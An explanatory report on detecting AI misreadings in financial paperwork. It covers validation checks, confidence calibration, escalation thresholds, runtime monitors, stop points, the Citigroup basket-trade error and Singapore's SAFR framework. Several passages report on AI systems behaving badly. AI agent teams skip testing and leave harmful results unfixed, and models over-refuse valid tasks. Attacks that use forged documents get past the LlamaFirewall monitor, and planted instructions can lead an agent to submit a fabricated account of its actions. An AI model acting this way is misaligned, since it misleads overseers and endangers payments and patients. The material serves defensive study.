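A range check compares a value with its usual range. If Northstar's past invoices ran from 20,000 to 90,000 rupees, the check catches 71,522.50 misread as 7,152,250 but misses 71,522.50 misread as 77,522.50. It also raises a false alarm when a genuine order is unusually large.

*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rules like these added little in tests by the Singaporean bank OCBC. Most of the wrong values in the test invoices and order forms were well formed, and the documents contained no account numbers with check digits.

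Software can also check whether the value appears on the page. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) treats a value that appears nowhere in the source as the strongest sign of invention. A real number from the wrong field would pass that check, so the method also looks for a nearby label such as "Amount Due". Jin and colleagues compare the value's position with where that field appeared on similar past documents. In one case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took the issue date from a print stamp in the footer and reported 99.5% confidence. Issue dates rarely appear in footers, and the bank's combined score gave the reading an 8% chance of being correct. The position check is weakest on unfamiliar layouts, so a new supplier's invoices are more likely to need review.

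### Arithmetic

The amounts on the Northstar invoice should add up:

51,000 + 9,750 + 10,772.50 = 71,522.50.

If the system reads 51,000 as 57,000, the figures no longer add up. Lonkar gives similar equations for bank statements, payslips and loan schedules. On a bank statement, for example, the previous balance plus credits minus debits should equal the new balance, after any adjustments.

These checks cannot catch a wrong payee or due date, or an error of scale that affects every figure equally. If the system drops every decimal point, all the amounts become 100 times too large but still add up. *MADP* (2026), a design for processing documents, raises its confidence to near certainty when the sums work, which reduces human review. This makes sense for misread digits, but it is risky for misread units because the sums can still work.

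Arithmetic checks need some tolerance for rounding. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) allows 0.5%, which is 358 rupees on the Northstar invoice but 5,000 euros on an invoice for 1 million euros. It also skips any equation with a missing field. A system that misses the tax line can therefore pass a check that it would fail if it misread the line, so firms should treat a missing required field as a failure.

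Rules catch errors only in the relationships that someone has written into them. In *FinVerBench* (2026), a rule-based checker found 52.8% of the errors planted in company accounts. It caught every error in the links between statements but only 31% of arithmetic errors and 14.2% of errors in year-on-year comparisons. It raised no false alarms, but it checked only relationships that held exactly in the original accounts. Everyday paperwork is less consistent. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports that a tool with 94% field accuracy passed 93% of its consistency checks. As Lonkar points out, some checks fail because the supplier made an arithmetic error, so a reviewer needs to see the original page.

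### Other records and the sender

Comparing the invoice with Meridian's purchase order would catch the missing decimal points, because the order records the price separately. It probably would not catch a wrong bank account, which Meridian has to check against its supplier file. Part deliveries, freight charges and agreed price changes cause false alarms. A wider tolerance reduces these but lets more small errors through. The order must also be independent of the invoice, because an order that a clerk created from the invoice will contain the same mistake.

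For a trading system, the second source may be another market data feed. None of the 26 options agents in Wang and Saxena's survey compared two feeds. This comparison can expose a stale or corrupted price, unless both feeds take their data from the same faulty source. Accurate feeds can also disagree briefly when prices move quickly, so a fixed tolerance will cause most of its false alarms when the market is busiest.

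Authentication establishes who sent a document and whether anyone has altered it. A digital signature can do both, and a firm can confirm new bank details by phoning the supplier on a number it already has. These checks catch a forged invoice even when its figures add up, but they miss mistakes in a genuine invoice and, in many cases, messages from a supplier's hacked mailbox. The system can still misread a document that passes them. An expired certificate or a change of email provider may cause a false alarm.

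### A second reading by a different method

Asking the same model the same question again mostly exposes errors that vary from run to run. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) instead had OpenAI's GPT-4o read each invoice with two different prompts. One asked for particular fields, which tends to produce invented values when a field is absent. The other asked what the page contained, which tends to miss inconspicuous fields. A field is suspect if the readings conflict or if only the first prompt produced a value. Adding the second reading cut the error rate among accepted fields from 6.5% to 4.3%, averaged over all possible acceptance thresholds. The test covered only 267 fields, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

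A conventional character reader may be more useful when one wrong character matters. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared five image-reading AI models with conventional readers on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic. When the team altered characters, every AI model reproduced the printed text less accurately than the conventional readers did. An AI model might similarly "correct" an unusual supplier name. However, conventional readers struggle with poor images, such as the scanned receipts in Berghaus and colleagues' tests, so many of their disagreements with an AI model on these documents would be false alarms.

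### Confidence, calibration and abstention

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the fields it marks as 90% certain are correct. Deciding which fields need review also requires scores that rank correct readings above wrong ones. A system that gets 80% of fields right and reports 80% for every field is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't show which fields are more likely to be wrong. A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct reading scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

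The system accepts fields that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors among the accepted fields but more work for people. Jin and colleagues set their threshold using documents with known answers, so that the error rate among accepted fields would very probably stay within a chosen limit. Their score combines the legibility of the page, the position of the value, the rule checks and agreement between two models. The table gives the share of fields their system could accept automatically.

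| Documents | At most 5% errors | At most 10% errors | At most 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic invoices | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |
| Advertising order forms | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% |

The models' own stated confidence was far less useful. Its AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, compared with more than 0.9 for the combined score, and it cleared at most 7.0% of fields at the 10% limit. Both models were small and got only 52% to 64% of fields right under the study's matching rules, so a more accurate model should clear more fields.

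Even the 5% limit is loose for payments. If 5% of accepted fields were wrong and errors were independent, about 40% of invoices with ten accepted fields would contain at least one error. The error rate may also exceed the limit if new documents differ from the ones used to set the threshold.

Studies of larger models find that the reliability of stated confidence varies widely. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and stated the probability that each answer was right. They were graded by Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. Five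 models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, although it was among the newest models and belongs to the same family as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A bank that switches to a cheaper model in the same family should therefore test the new model's confidence again.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six leading models on questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents, many of them irrelevant. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for 118 of its 123 answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98%, but only 81% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 did better. Where it stated at least 90% confidence, its average was 94% and 89% of its answers were right. Across the six models, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%. An audit found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers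 wrong, and provisional regrading reduced that share to about half. No model declined to answer, but the test required an answer each time.

Firms can correct for a model's overconfidence if its more confident answers are still more likely to be right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found that a version of GPT-5.6 greatly overestimated its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry but tended to give higher odds to the ones it did settle. A bank with a similar model could measure how often answers at each confidence level are right on its own documents, then use those rates in place of the stated figures. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about their accuracy, which their stated confidence barely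 reflects. A firm that runs an open model can use this information instead of the stated confidence, but customers of closed models generally cannot access it.

Models also tend to answer when they should abstain. Zhou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Blind Compliance*, gave 15 models 1,600 tasks that were impossible because, for example, the text was blurred, a needed figure was missing or the question contradicted the page. GPT-5 noticed the problem in 15% of cases by default and in 84% when told to check first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best without that instruction, at 50%. The instruction also made many models refuse more valid tasks. Telling models to verify only if needed reduced these refusals in the models tested, so firms should try several wordings and count needless refusals as well as missed problems.

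### The escalation rule

Whether a case is worth escalating depends on four quantities: the probability p that the system has misread it, the loss L if the firm acts on the misreading, the cost c of a review and the probability q that the reviewer catches the error. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the firm pays c and still loses L when the reviewer misses the error, for an expected cost of c + (1 − q)pL. Review is cheaper when

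c + (1 − q)pL < pL,

which simplifies to

p × q × L > c.

Suppose a misreading would lose the firm €1,500 (L), a review costs €4 (c) and reviewers catch 70% of errors (q). The threshold is then 4 / (0.7 × 1,500), or about 0.4%, so the firm should escalate unless it is more than 99.6% sure of the reading. L is the money the firm would actually lose, which may be much less than the invoice amount if a regular supplier returns overpayments. For a loss of €50,000, the threshold falls to about 0.01%. For a loss of €5, a €4 review is never worthwhile, because it saves at most €3.50 on average.

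Underestimating p costs the firm more than overestimating it. Suppose the system estimates 0.1% when the truth is 2%. It skips a €4 review that would have saved €21 on average, so the firm loses €170,000 over 10,000 such cases. If it estimates 2% when the truth is 0.1%, unnecessary reviews waste about €30,000 over the same number of cases. A firm that is unsure of p should therefore use the average of the plausible values, weighted by their probability, rather than the most likely one. If p is probably 0.1% but has a one-in-ten chance of being 5%, the average is 0.59%, and the firm should escalate.

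Few firms can estimate such small probabilities from a model's stated confidence. By the 3/n rule, a firm needs about 750 error-free cases of a given document type to show that p is below 0.4% for that type.

A failed check can raise p enough to justify a review. Suppose a system misreads 50 of 10,000 invoices, and a check flags 40 of those along with 2% of the correctly read ones. Of the 239 flagged invoices, 199 are false alarms. A flagged invoice still has a 17% chance of being misread, more than 40 times the threshold, so reviewing it is clearly worthwhile. For the rest, the chance is about 0.1%, and the firm can let them through. This calculation assumes that flagged invoices go to a reviewer. A false alarm costs much more if the system simply rejects the payment.

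### Using a second AI model as the checker

A second model can check every case cheaply, but it helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's. Having a model check its own answers is a particularly poor choice. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers about medical images without knowing which model had written them. One model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were more than four times as high when the answer was its own.

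Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The rate was higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models, which are the ones a bank would want to use. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

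Suppose one model misreads 2% of invoices, and the checker also misreads half of those, giving the same wrong value in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. Then 0.6% of all invoices contain an error that both models agree on, which is still above the 0.4% threshold. If the errors were independent, the figure would be at most 0.04%.

Adding more models may not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote often went against it. The overlap may be smaller in finance. Sánchez found a correlation of 0.43 between the models' results, which fell to 0.21 after regrading.

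Two models that receive the same blurred scan may both read a 3 as an 8, and the best remedy then is a better copy, such as the supplier's original file. Disagreement between models is still a useful warning. Jin and colleagues found that adding a second model from another company raised the share of real invoice fields cleared at the 5% limit from about 21% to 28%.

When several agents divide the work, each may leave the checking to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but the researchers made it impossible to do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of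 sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

The teams tested the complete system less often, found fewer harmful results and were less likely to try to fix the ones they found. These three differences explained 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on a second task, recommending news articles. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to focus on safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a lead agent that could change any part of the system.

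None of the tasks involved payments, and all the models were Claude models. Still, an invoice pipeline with separate agents for capture, matching and payment has a similar structure. A firm that adds a checking agent should have it test the whole path from the invoice page to the proposed payment and let it stop the payment.

### Run-time monitors and content filters

FinHarness (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for financial agents, looks for warning signs that build up over several steps. It uses fixed rules to score the user's request and each proposed action for signs such as large amounts, false urgency and approval codes that do not exist. If the last five scores total more than 1, a stronger AI model judges the action; otherwise a cheaper one does. The monitor blocks actions judged unsafe and, in uncertain cases, gives the agent a list of the warning signs. In one example,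 a customer pressed for approval of a suspicious 20-million-yuan invoice. Each of the five steps scored only 0.22, but the total of 1.10 triggered the stronger judge, and the agent referred the case to a person.

The researchers tested several arrangements on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases, using GPT-4o mini as the agent.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate cases approved |
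|---|---|---|
| No added monitor | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| Stronger judge at every step, without FinHarness | 17.8% | 36.4% |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
| FinHarness, always using the stronger judge | 8.4% | 37.4% |
| LlamaFirewall, warnings only | 40.2% | 50.5% |
| LlamaFirewall, warnings treated as blocks | 5.6% | 26.2% |

FinHarness did not clearly outperform running a stronger judge at every step, but it used that judge for only a fifth of its checks. LlamaFirewall, a general security tool, either failed to reduce the number of successful attacks or blocked many legitimate cases. One of its scanners flagged none of the 311 steps, because it looks for typical prompt-injection phrases and these attacks used forged documents and false authority. When the stronger judge ran before each action rather than after, the attack success rate fell from 38.3% to 17.8%.

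The test ran each case once, with an agent that approved fewer than half of the legitimate cases even without a monitor. It also measured resistance to deliberate attacks, so its results are weak evidence of how many accidental misreadings FinHarness would catch.

General content filters are even less suited to that job, because a misread total contains nothing offensive or dangerous. They also miss most of the financial risks that appear in text, such as leaked confidential information or improper investment advice. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Bloomberg of four filters on 10,400 questions, most of them written to provoke such problems. The filters caught 7% to 22% of the unsafe questions and 1% to 12% of the unsafe answers, and flagged almost no ordinary business questions. When the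 researchers added financial risks to the filters' instructions, the best filter caught 35% of the unsafe questions but also flagged 33% of the ordinary ones.

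## Stop points in critical processes

A runtime check produces a score or a warning, which doesn't help if the payment goes ahead anyway. A stop point holds the payment. For example, if the bank account on the Northstar invoice differs from the one in Meridian's supplier file, the payment is held until someone has phoned Northstar, regardless of the AI system's confidence in its reading.

### How a stop point works

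The best triggers are conditions that ordinary software can evaluate without using the model that proposed the action, such as "the supplier's account changed in the last 30 days." A trigger like "the payment seems unusual" works badly if the same model evaluates it, because that model may already have misread the invoice. As with the arithmetic checks, missing data should count as a failure and trigger the stop.

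The freeze then has to cover everything that depends on the suspect reading. If it covers only one attempted transfer, an agent may try again with two payments of half the amount. Linked transactions also need to stop together. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a decision by the British regulator that supervises the soundness of banks, describes how a client asked Citigroup's London trading company in May 2018 to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff split the purchase and resubmitted 2 million shares, but did not notice until after the market closed that the sale had also failed. The lone purchase moved the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price reverted the next morning.

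The details of a payment must also stay fixed after release. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the AI system and tying it to an exact amount, recipient and account. An agent that changes any of these has to request approval again. The system should also repeat its checks at release, since a colleague may have paid the invoice another way during the wait.

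The reviewer deciding whether to release a payment needs to see the proposed payment, the rule that stopped it and the evidence needed to decide. For the changed account, that means both account numbers, the document containing the change request, and the phone number Meridian had on file before the document arrived. Calling a number from the suspect invoice could connect the reviewer to the thief.

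The agent should not hold the credentials to release its own payments, and the maker-checker rule bars the employee who entered a transaction from releasing it. A hard block is stricter because nobody it stops can lift it. If a genuine payment exceeds the limit, someone outside the process has to raise the limit, and the firm should record who did so and when the old limit returns.

Firms also have to decide in advance what happens if nobody responds to a stop. Suppose the stop occurs on 10 November and the Northstar invoice is due on the 17th. A named reviewer could have two working days to respond before the case passes to a deputy. If it is still open on the 16th, Meridian tells Northstar that the payment will be late and holds it until the reviewer or deputy decides.

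Holding a decision can also cause harm. If a trading firm holds an order that would reduce its exposure to a falling market, its losses may grow every hour. An insurer that delays a claim for emergency repairs may leave a customer without heating. These processes need a reviewer on duty or a fallback that does little harm if it is wrong, such as a small advance on the claim.

### Choosing where to stop

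IMDA, Singapore's regulator for the digital sector, lists the reversibility of an agent's actions as a factor in the agent's risk, along with their scope and the agent's autonomy. A firm can apply this by assessing each action in a process separately. The table shows this assessment for the invoice and the loan, along with the value at stake and the effect on the customer.

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | What a misreading could cost | Stop point |
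|---|---|---|---|
| Record the invoice total | Yes, by correcting the record | Nothing until a later step relies on it | None; runtime checks are enough |
| Change Northstar's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | Every later payment to Northstar | Always, until a phone call confirms the change |
| Pay the account on file | Often, if the supplier cooperates | Usually the time spent recovering an overpayment | Only if the invoice and the order disagree |
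| Pay a new supplier | Often not | Possibly the whole amount | Always, until someone has verified the supplier |
| Refuse a 4,000-euro loan | On paper | The applicant may lose a purchase or borrow elsewhere at a higher rate | If the refusal relies on missing or conflicting documents |

Setting these stops by transaction value alone would put some of them in the wrong place. Changing bank details moves no money that day, and refusing a loan never moves any, but either can do more damage than slightly overpaying a regular supplier.

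A stop point is generally most useful just before an action the firm cannot undo. By then the system has read all its inputs, so one stop can catch errors from any earlier step. An earlier stop makes sense where later steps would hide a conflict, as when software overwrites the old bank details and then matches the invoice to the new ones.

Each stop takes reviewers' time. A firm that makes 5,000 payments a day and stops 2% of them creates 100 cases, or ten hours of work at six minutes each. At 10%, the work takes 50 hours a day, and a team of three will either fall behind or start releasing payments without reviewing them. The escalation rule above can help a firm decide which stops are worth that time.

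### Hard blocks, soft warnings and the Citigroup basket trade

Soft warnings suit conditions that are often harmless, such as an order somewhat larger than usual, while hard blocks suit actions the firm would never want. Hard blocks must still allow the largest genuine transaction. A trading accident at Citigroup in 2022 tested both controls on the same order. The account here comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority and from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British markets.

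On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for its value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was priced at more than $7,600, so the entry produced 349 orders worth $444 billion in total.

The trader checked the total in a field that multiplied the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

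At 08:56 a pop-up box listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 from hard blocks. The rest were soft, and the box offered a choice between "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader overrode them without reading the whole list. A soft warning about the basket's total value, which was supposed to stay below $100 million, was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing data. A final box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

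| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on to the electronic trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected there because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The orders went to an algorithm that spreads sales over the day. At 09:07 the trader noticed a strange position in a separate risk system, and after several attempts he or she cancelled all the orders at 09:10. By then Citigroup had sold shares worth $1.4 billion, less than 1% of the orders that had reached the algorithm. A European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it about £62 million in total, partly for wider failings in its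 trading controls.

The hard blocks removed more than half of the basket by value, but they were far too loose. One cancelled any single order above $2 billion, about 12,000 times the average intended order of about $166,000. London also had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, and the FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup added one in London 11 days after the accident and cut the limit for single orders to $250 million.

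Even the new block would let through a basket of $580 million, ten times the intended size. Errors of that size need a better soft warning than the one the trader dismissed. For example, the screen could require the trader to type the intended total, then compare it with the basket's actual total. Someone who meant to sell $58 million would type 58 million, and the mismatch would be obvious. With an "OK" button, the trader could dismiss the warning without entering any information or noticing the error.

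Slow execution gave the remaining controls time to work, but they worked unevenly. One suspended trading in a share after its price had moved by 15%. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. A monitoring screen also showed 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched the screen was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate the alerts. A different team emailed that desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, got no answer and followed up four hours later. None of the alerts halted trading, so it continued while they were awaiting review.

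The trader made this mistake without AI, so the case does not show how often AI systems make similar ones. But it resembles the misreadings described earlier, in which a correct number ends up in the wrong field or with the wrong unit. A block on the total value works the same way whether a person or an agent filled in the field.

Soft warnings transfer less well to AI agents. An agent could read all 711 lines in seconds, but if it treats the basket as worth $58 million, it may override the warnings as mistaken. Warnings about an agent's actions should therefore go to a person or to separate software that can hold the order.

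Agents are just as vulnerable to the missing data feed, because an agent that checked its order in the same field would have seen the same reassuring number. Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time instead of following a trade through all of them, so its tests were unlikely to reveal how one missing price could affect both the trader's check and the basket warning. A firm with an AI pipeline could test this scenario by putting the value in the wrong field and disconnecting the price feed to see where the order stops. It should not rely on the agent to notice the error in a different system 11 minutes later.

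### Rules in software and rules in instructions

A bank can instruct a model never to pay a new account without approval, or it can have separate software reject such payments. Written instructions are easy to add and can cover situations that are hard to define in code, such as a customer who seems confused. But the model can misread them too, and the outdated procedure in *TRACE* shows that a model can follow instructions correctly and still get the wrong result. Separate software applies its rule every time, but it can check only the data it receives.

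A rule also has to be enforced in the right piece of software. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* recounts how a man in Melbourne asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent cancelled the booking of the person ahead of him and could not restore it. The column compares this to brokers that enforce order limits only on the customer's screen. Those limits stop a person using the screen but not an agent that sends orders directly to the broker's server.

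*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, May 2026) reports an experiment by two researchers at the Spanish bank Santander that compared the two approaches. They generated 300 synthetic cases, divided equally between credit approvals, fraud alerts, sanctions screening, money-laundering reviews and concentrations of risk. Each case had a risk score and a completeness score between 0 and 1, an amount, up to five warning flags and some background on the customer. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each case, and give its reasons.

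Under the first regime, the model received the bank's policy as written instructions and interpreted it on its own. The second regime added four controls outside the model. The most important were hard gates, which decided some cases before the model processed them. One gate escalated any case above $1 million with a risk score over 0.7, and another deferred any case with a completeness score below 0.15. A different gate acted after the model had answered and overrode its answer if the completeness score was below 0.3. The gates decided 32.7% of the cases.

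The other three controls dealt with how the model reached its answer. One rejected very short or repetitive reasons and escalated the case after two failed retries. Another required three candidate decisions before any scoring began, so that the model could not leave out an option unnoticed. The third set the random numbers in advance to prevent the model from adapting its scores to them.

The experiment focused mainly on empty deferrals, which send a case to a person without a useful explanation. One began, "The case requires further review due to the complexity of the situation." Each deferral was scored with a checklist on whether it gave specific details and whether it explained why they prevented a decision. It counted as empty if it scored below 0.3 on either. Accuracy was measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for guesses. All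 300 cases were run under each regime in four conditions.

| Condition | Empty deferrals: instructions only | Empty deferrals: with outside controls | Correlation: instructions only | Correlation: with outside controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.3% | 7.4% | 0.433 | 0.884 |
| Risk scores shifted, mostly upwards | 50.0% | 13.5% | 0.437 | 0.830 |
| Information removed | 45.3% | 8.8% | 0.204 | 0.285 |
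| Scores moved close to the gates' thresholds | 46.5% | 25.6% | 0.294 | 0.534 |

The fall in empty deferrals overstates the improvement, because deferrals written by the gates received full marks automatically, without going through the checklist. About 41% of the model's own deferrals under the second regime were still empty, so the controls did not get the model to explain its deferrals. The drop from 27.3% to 7.4% in baseline cases could also be due to chance, because the model deferred so few of them under the first regime. Only the difference in cases with information removed was statistically significant.

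The gates' messages have some value. One showed a completeness score of 0.112, below the required 0.15, and included a note that further documents could resolve the case. This is more useful than a remark about complexity, but a reviewer would still have to find out which documents were missing.

The rise in accuracy is also partly built in, because the rules that supplied the correct answers used the same risk scores, flags and completeness scores as the gates, with some similar thresholds. Even so, the gates cannot explain the whole improvement. The share of correct decisions rose by 48.7 percentage points, from 42.2% to 90.9%, while the gates decided only 32.7% of cases, so at least 16 points must have come from cases that the model still decided. The source of those 16 points remains unclear. The researchers also switched off individual controls, but they compared the quality of the explanations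 and the stability of the decisions, and none of these trials removed the gates as a whole.

The scoring method explains the low accuracy when information was removed. The answer key was fixed before the researchers removed anything, so if a complete file called for approval and the system deferred the incomplete version, a sensible decision was scored as wrong.

In a separate test, the researchers reduced the completeness score to 0.10 in a fifth of the cases and counted how many the system newly deferred or escalated. It did so in 33 cases (55%) with the outside controls and 21 (35%) without them. But 0.10 is below the gate's threshold of 0.15, so the gates should have intercepted all of these cases. The other 45% were probably cases that the system had already deferred or escalated with the full information, or that another gate declined. The test confirms that the gate works as programmed,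 but not that the system can recognise missing information in a real loan file, where nobody supplies a completeness score.

The experiment's biggest limitation for misreading is that all the gates received correct numbers. In a working bank, software or another model would have to derive the risk and completeness scores from documents, and a gate that receives a wrong score will make the wrong decision just as reliably. The model also remained sensitive to presentation under the outside controls. Reversing the order of the fields and softening the language about risk changed 26.0% of decisions, compared with 33.3% under instructions alone.

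Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024, and a current model would probably follow the written policy more closely. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González tested no other model, so the size of the gap today is unknown. The case for putting firm limits in software holds either way, because if a bank can state a rule exactly and has trustworthy data to apply it to, it has little reason to let any model decide whether the rule applies.

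### One payment through the Singapore framework

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with a group of banks and technology firms. SAFR is a general design for such software, intended as an industry reference that firms can adapt. It is not regulatory guidance or a statement of what supervisors expect (Baker McKenzie, 2026), and MAS does not run it as a service.

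SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Suppose Meridian's bank offers an agent that pays invoices, and Meridian has authorised it to pay known suppliers up to 100,000 rupees when an invoice matches an order. The agent reads the Northstar invoice and proposes to pay 71,522.50 rupees.

The agent submits its proposal in a structured record called a governance envelope. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes this as a record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. For Northstar, the envelope would contain the amount and account, the matching purchase order, and a list of the documents the agent opened and the checks it ran.

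First, the agent identity component checks the agent against its entry in a register, so that an unknown program cannot submit payments under the agent's name. If the identity is valid, the bank retrieves the relevant rules from its controls repository. These may come from the law, the bank's own policies, the terms of the product or Meridian's authorisation. Some rules are exact, such as the limit of 100,000 rupees, while others require judgement, such as whether the evidence in the envelope is good enough.

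The disposition engine then applies the rules and chooses one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | When it might apply to Northstar |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The payment does not go ahead | The agent has dropped the decimal point and proposes 7,152,250 rupees |
| Escalate | The payment waits for a person | The invoice names a new bank account |
| Execute | The payment goes out automatically | The amount, order and account all match |
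| Observe | The payment goes out, with a flag for monitoring | Everything matches, but Northstar has started using a new invoice layout |

Only escalation creates a stop that a person can release. Observation creates no stop, so it is a poor choice for a payment that the bank could not recover. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, lists the five factors that SAFR uses to set the outcome: reversibility, the amount of money, the effect on the customer, regulatory sensitivity and how unusual the action is. Boksic's claim that SAFR needs monitoring software to work deserves less weight because Boksic writes for a company that sells it, but the description of the framework matches the other accounts.

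Finally, the audit log stores the envelope, the rules applied, the outcome and the reasons for it, in a form that makes any alteration detectable. It also records how long each stage took, so it would show if the Northstar payment waited three days for an answer. This would help with one of the problems that, according to Boksic, SAFR identifies in current practice, where an escalation may be only an email or a dashboard flag with no deadline.

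A firm can build the envelope into the agent or, as Fintech News Singapore explains, install a gateway that intercepts the agent's calls to other systems. The gateway seems safer for stopping payments, because the agent cannot bypass it by failing to submit an envelope, if it has no other route to the payment system. But the gateway may receive less information about the reason for a payment.

Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards* compares the checkpoint to a second person's approval at machine speed. This somewhat overstates what the software can do, because the disposition engine can apply only the controls in its repository. A second person may notice that Northstar has never charged for calibration before, even though no rule covers it.

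The bigger weakness is that the envelope relies on the agent's own reading. If the agent misreads 71,522.50 as 77,522.50, it will unknowingly submit a complete envelope with the wrong amount. Because the agent is genuine and the payment is below the limit, the engine will approve it unless one of the controls compares the amount with the purchase order. That control should fetch the order directly from Meridian's records instead of relying on the agent's statement that the two match. The same precaution helps against deliberate attacks. Boksic notes that SAFR acknowledges that planted instructions could lead an agent to submit a consistent but fabricated account of its actions.

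Banks and payment firms have applied SAFR to payments, treasury operations, wealth management and work with clients. Fintech News Singapore lists examples from Mastercard, Visa, Ant International and others, but gives no figures for errors caught or missed.

The identity check is also easier to perform on a bank's own agents than on customers' agents. In November 2026, The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* reported that JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup had blocked or restricted outside agents' access to accounts, and that MAS was planning a "Know Your Agent" protocol to let agents make transactions securely. Until banks have a protocol like this, they can block a customer's agent but cannot reliably find out what the customer authorised it to do.

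## Restrictions on what the system may do

SAFR's checkpoint can approve a wrong payment because it relies on the agent's own reading of the invoice. A cap on the payment itself does not depend on that reading. If Meridian's bank refuses to send more than 100,000 rupees at a time on the agent's instructions, a payment of 7,152,250 rupees fails even if nobody has noticed the missing decimal point. A payment of 77,522.50 rupees instead of 71,522.50 still goes through, but no single misreading, including kinds nobody has thought of, can cost Meridian more than 100,000 rupees.

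### The loss bound

Suppose that each payment can be at most c and that the agent makes n payments before someone finds the fault and stops it. The loss is then at most

c × n.

An agent with a cap of €200 per payment that makes 500 payments a day could lose up to €300,000 in three days. The actual loss would usually be much smaller, since most payments would be correct and most of the wrong ones would be below the cap. This maximum matters most for misreadings that repeat, such as reading cents as euros, because they can make nearly every payment wrong.

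A cumulative cap limits the total however many payments the agent makes. *APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for online services, states the guarantee formally. If software checks each request before payment and accepts only what fits within a budget B, the accepted amounts satisfy

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

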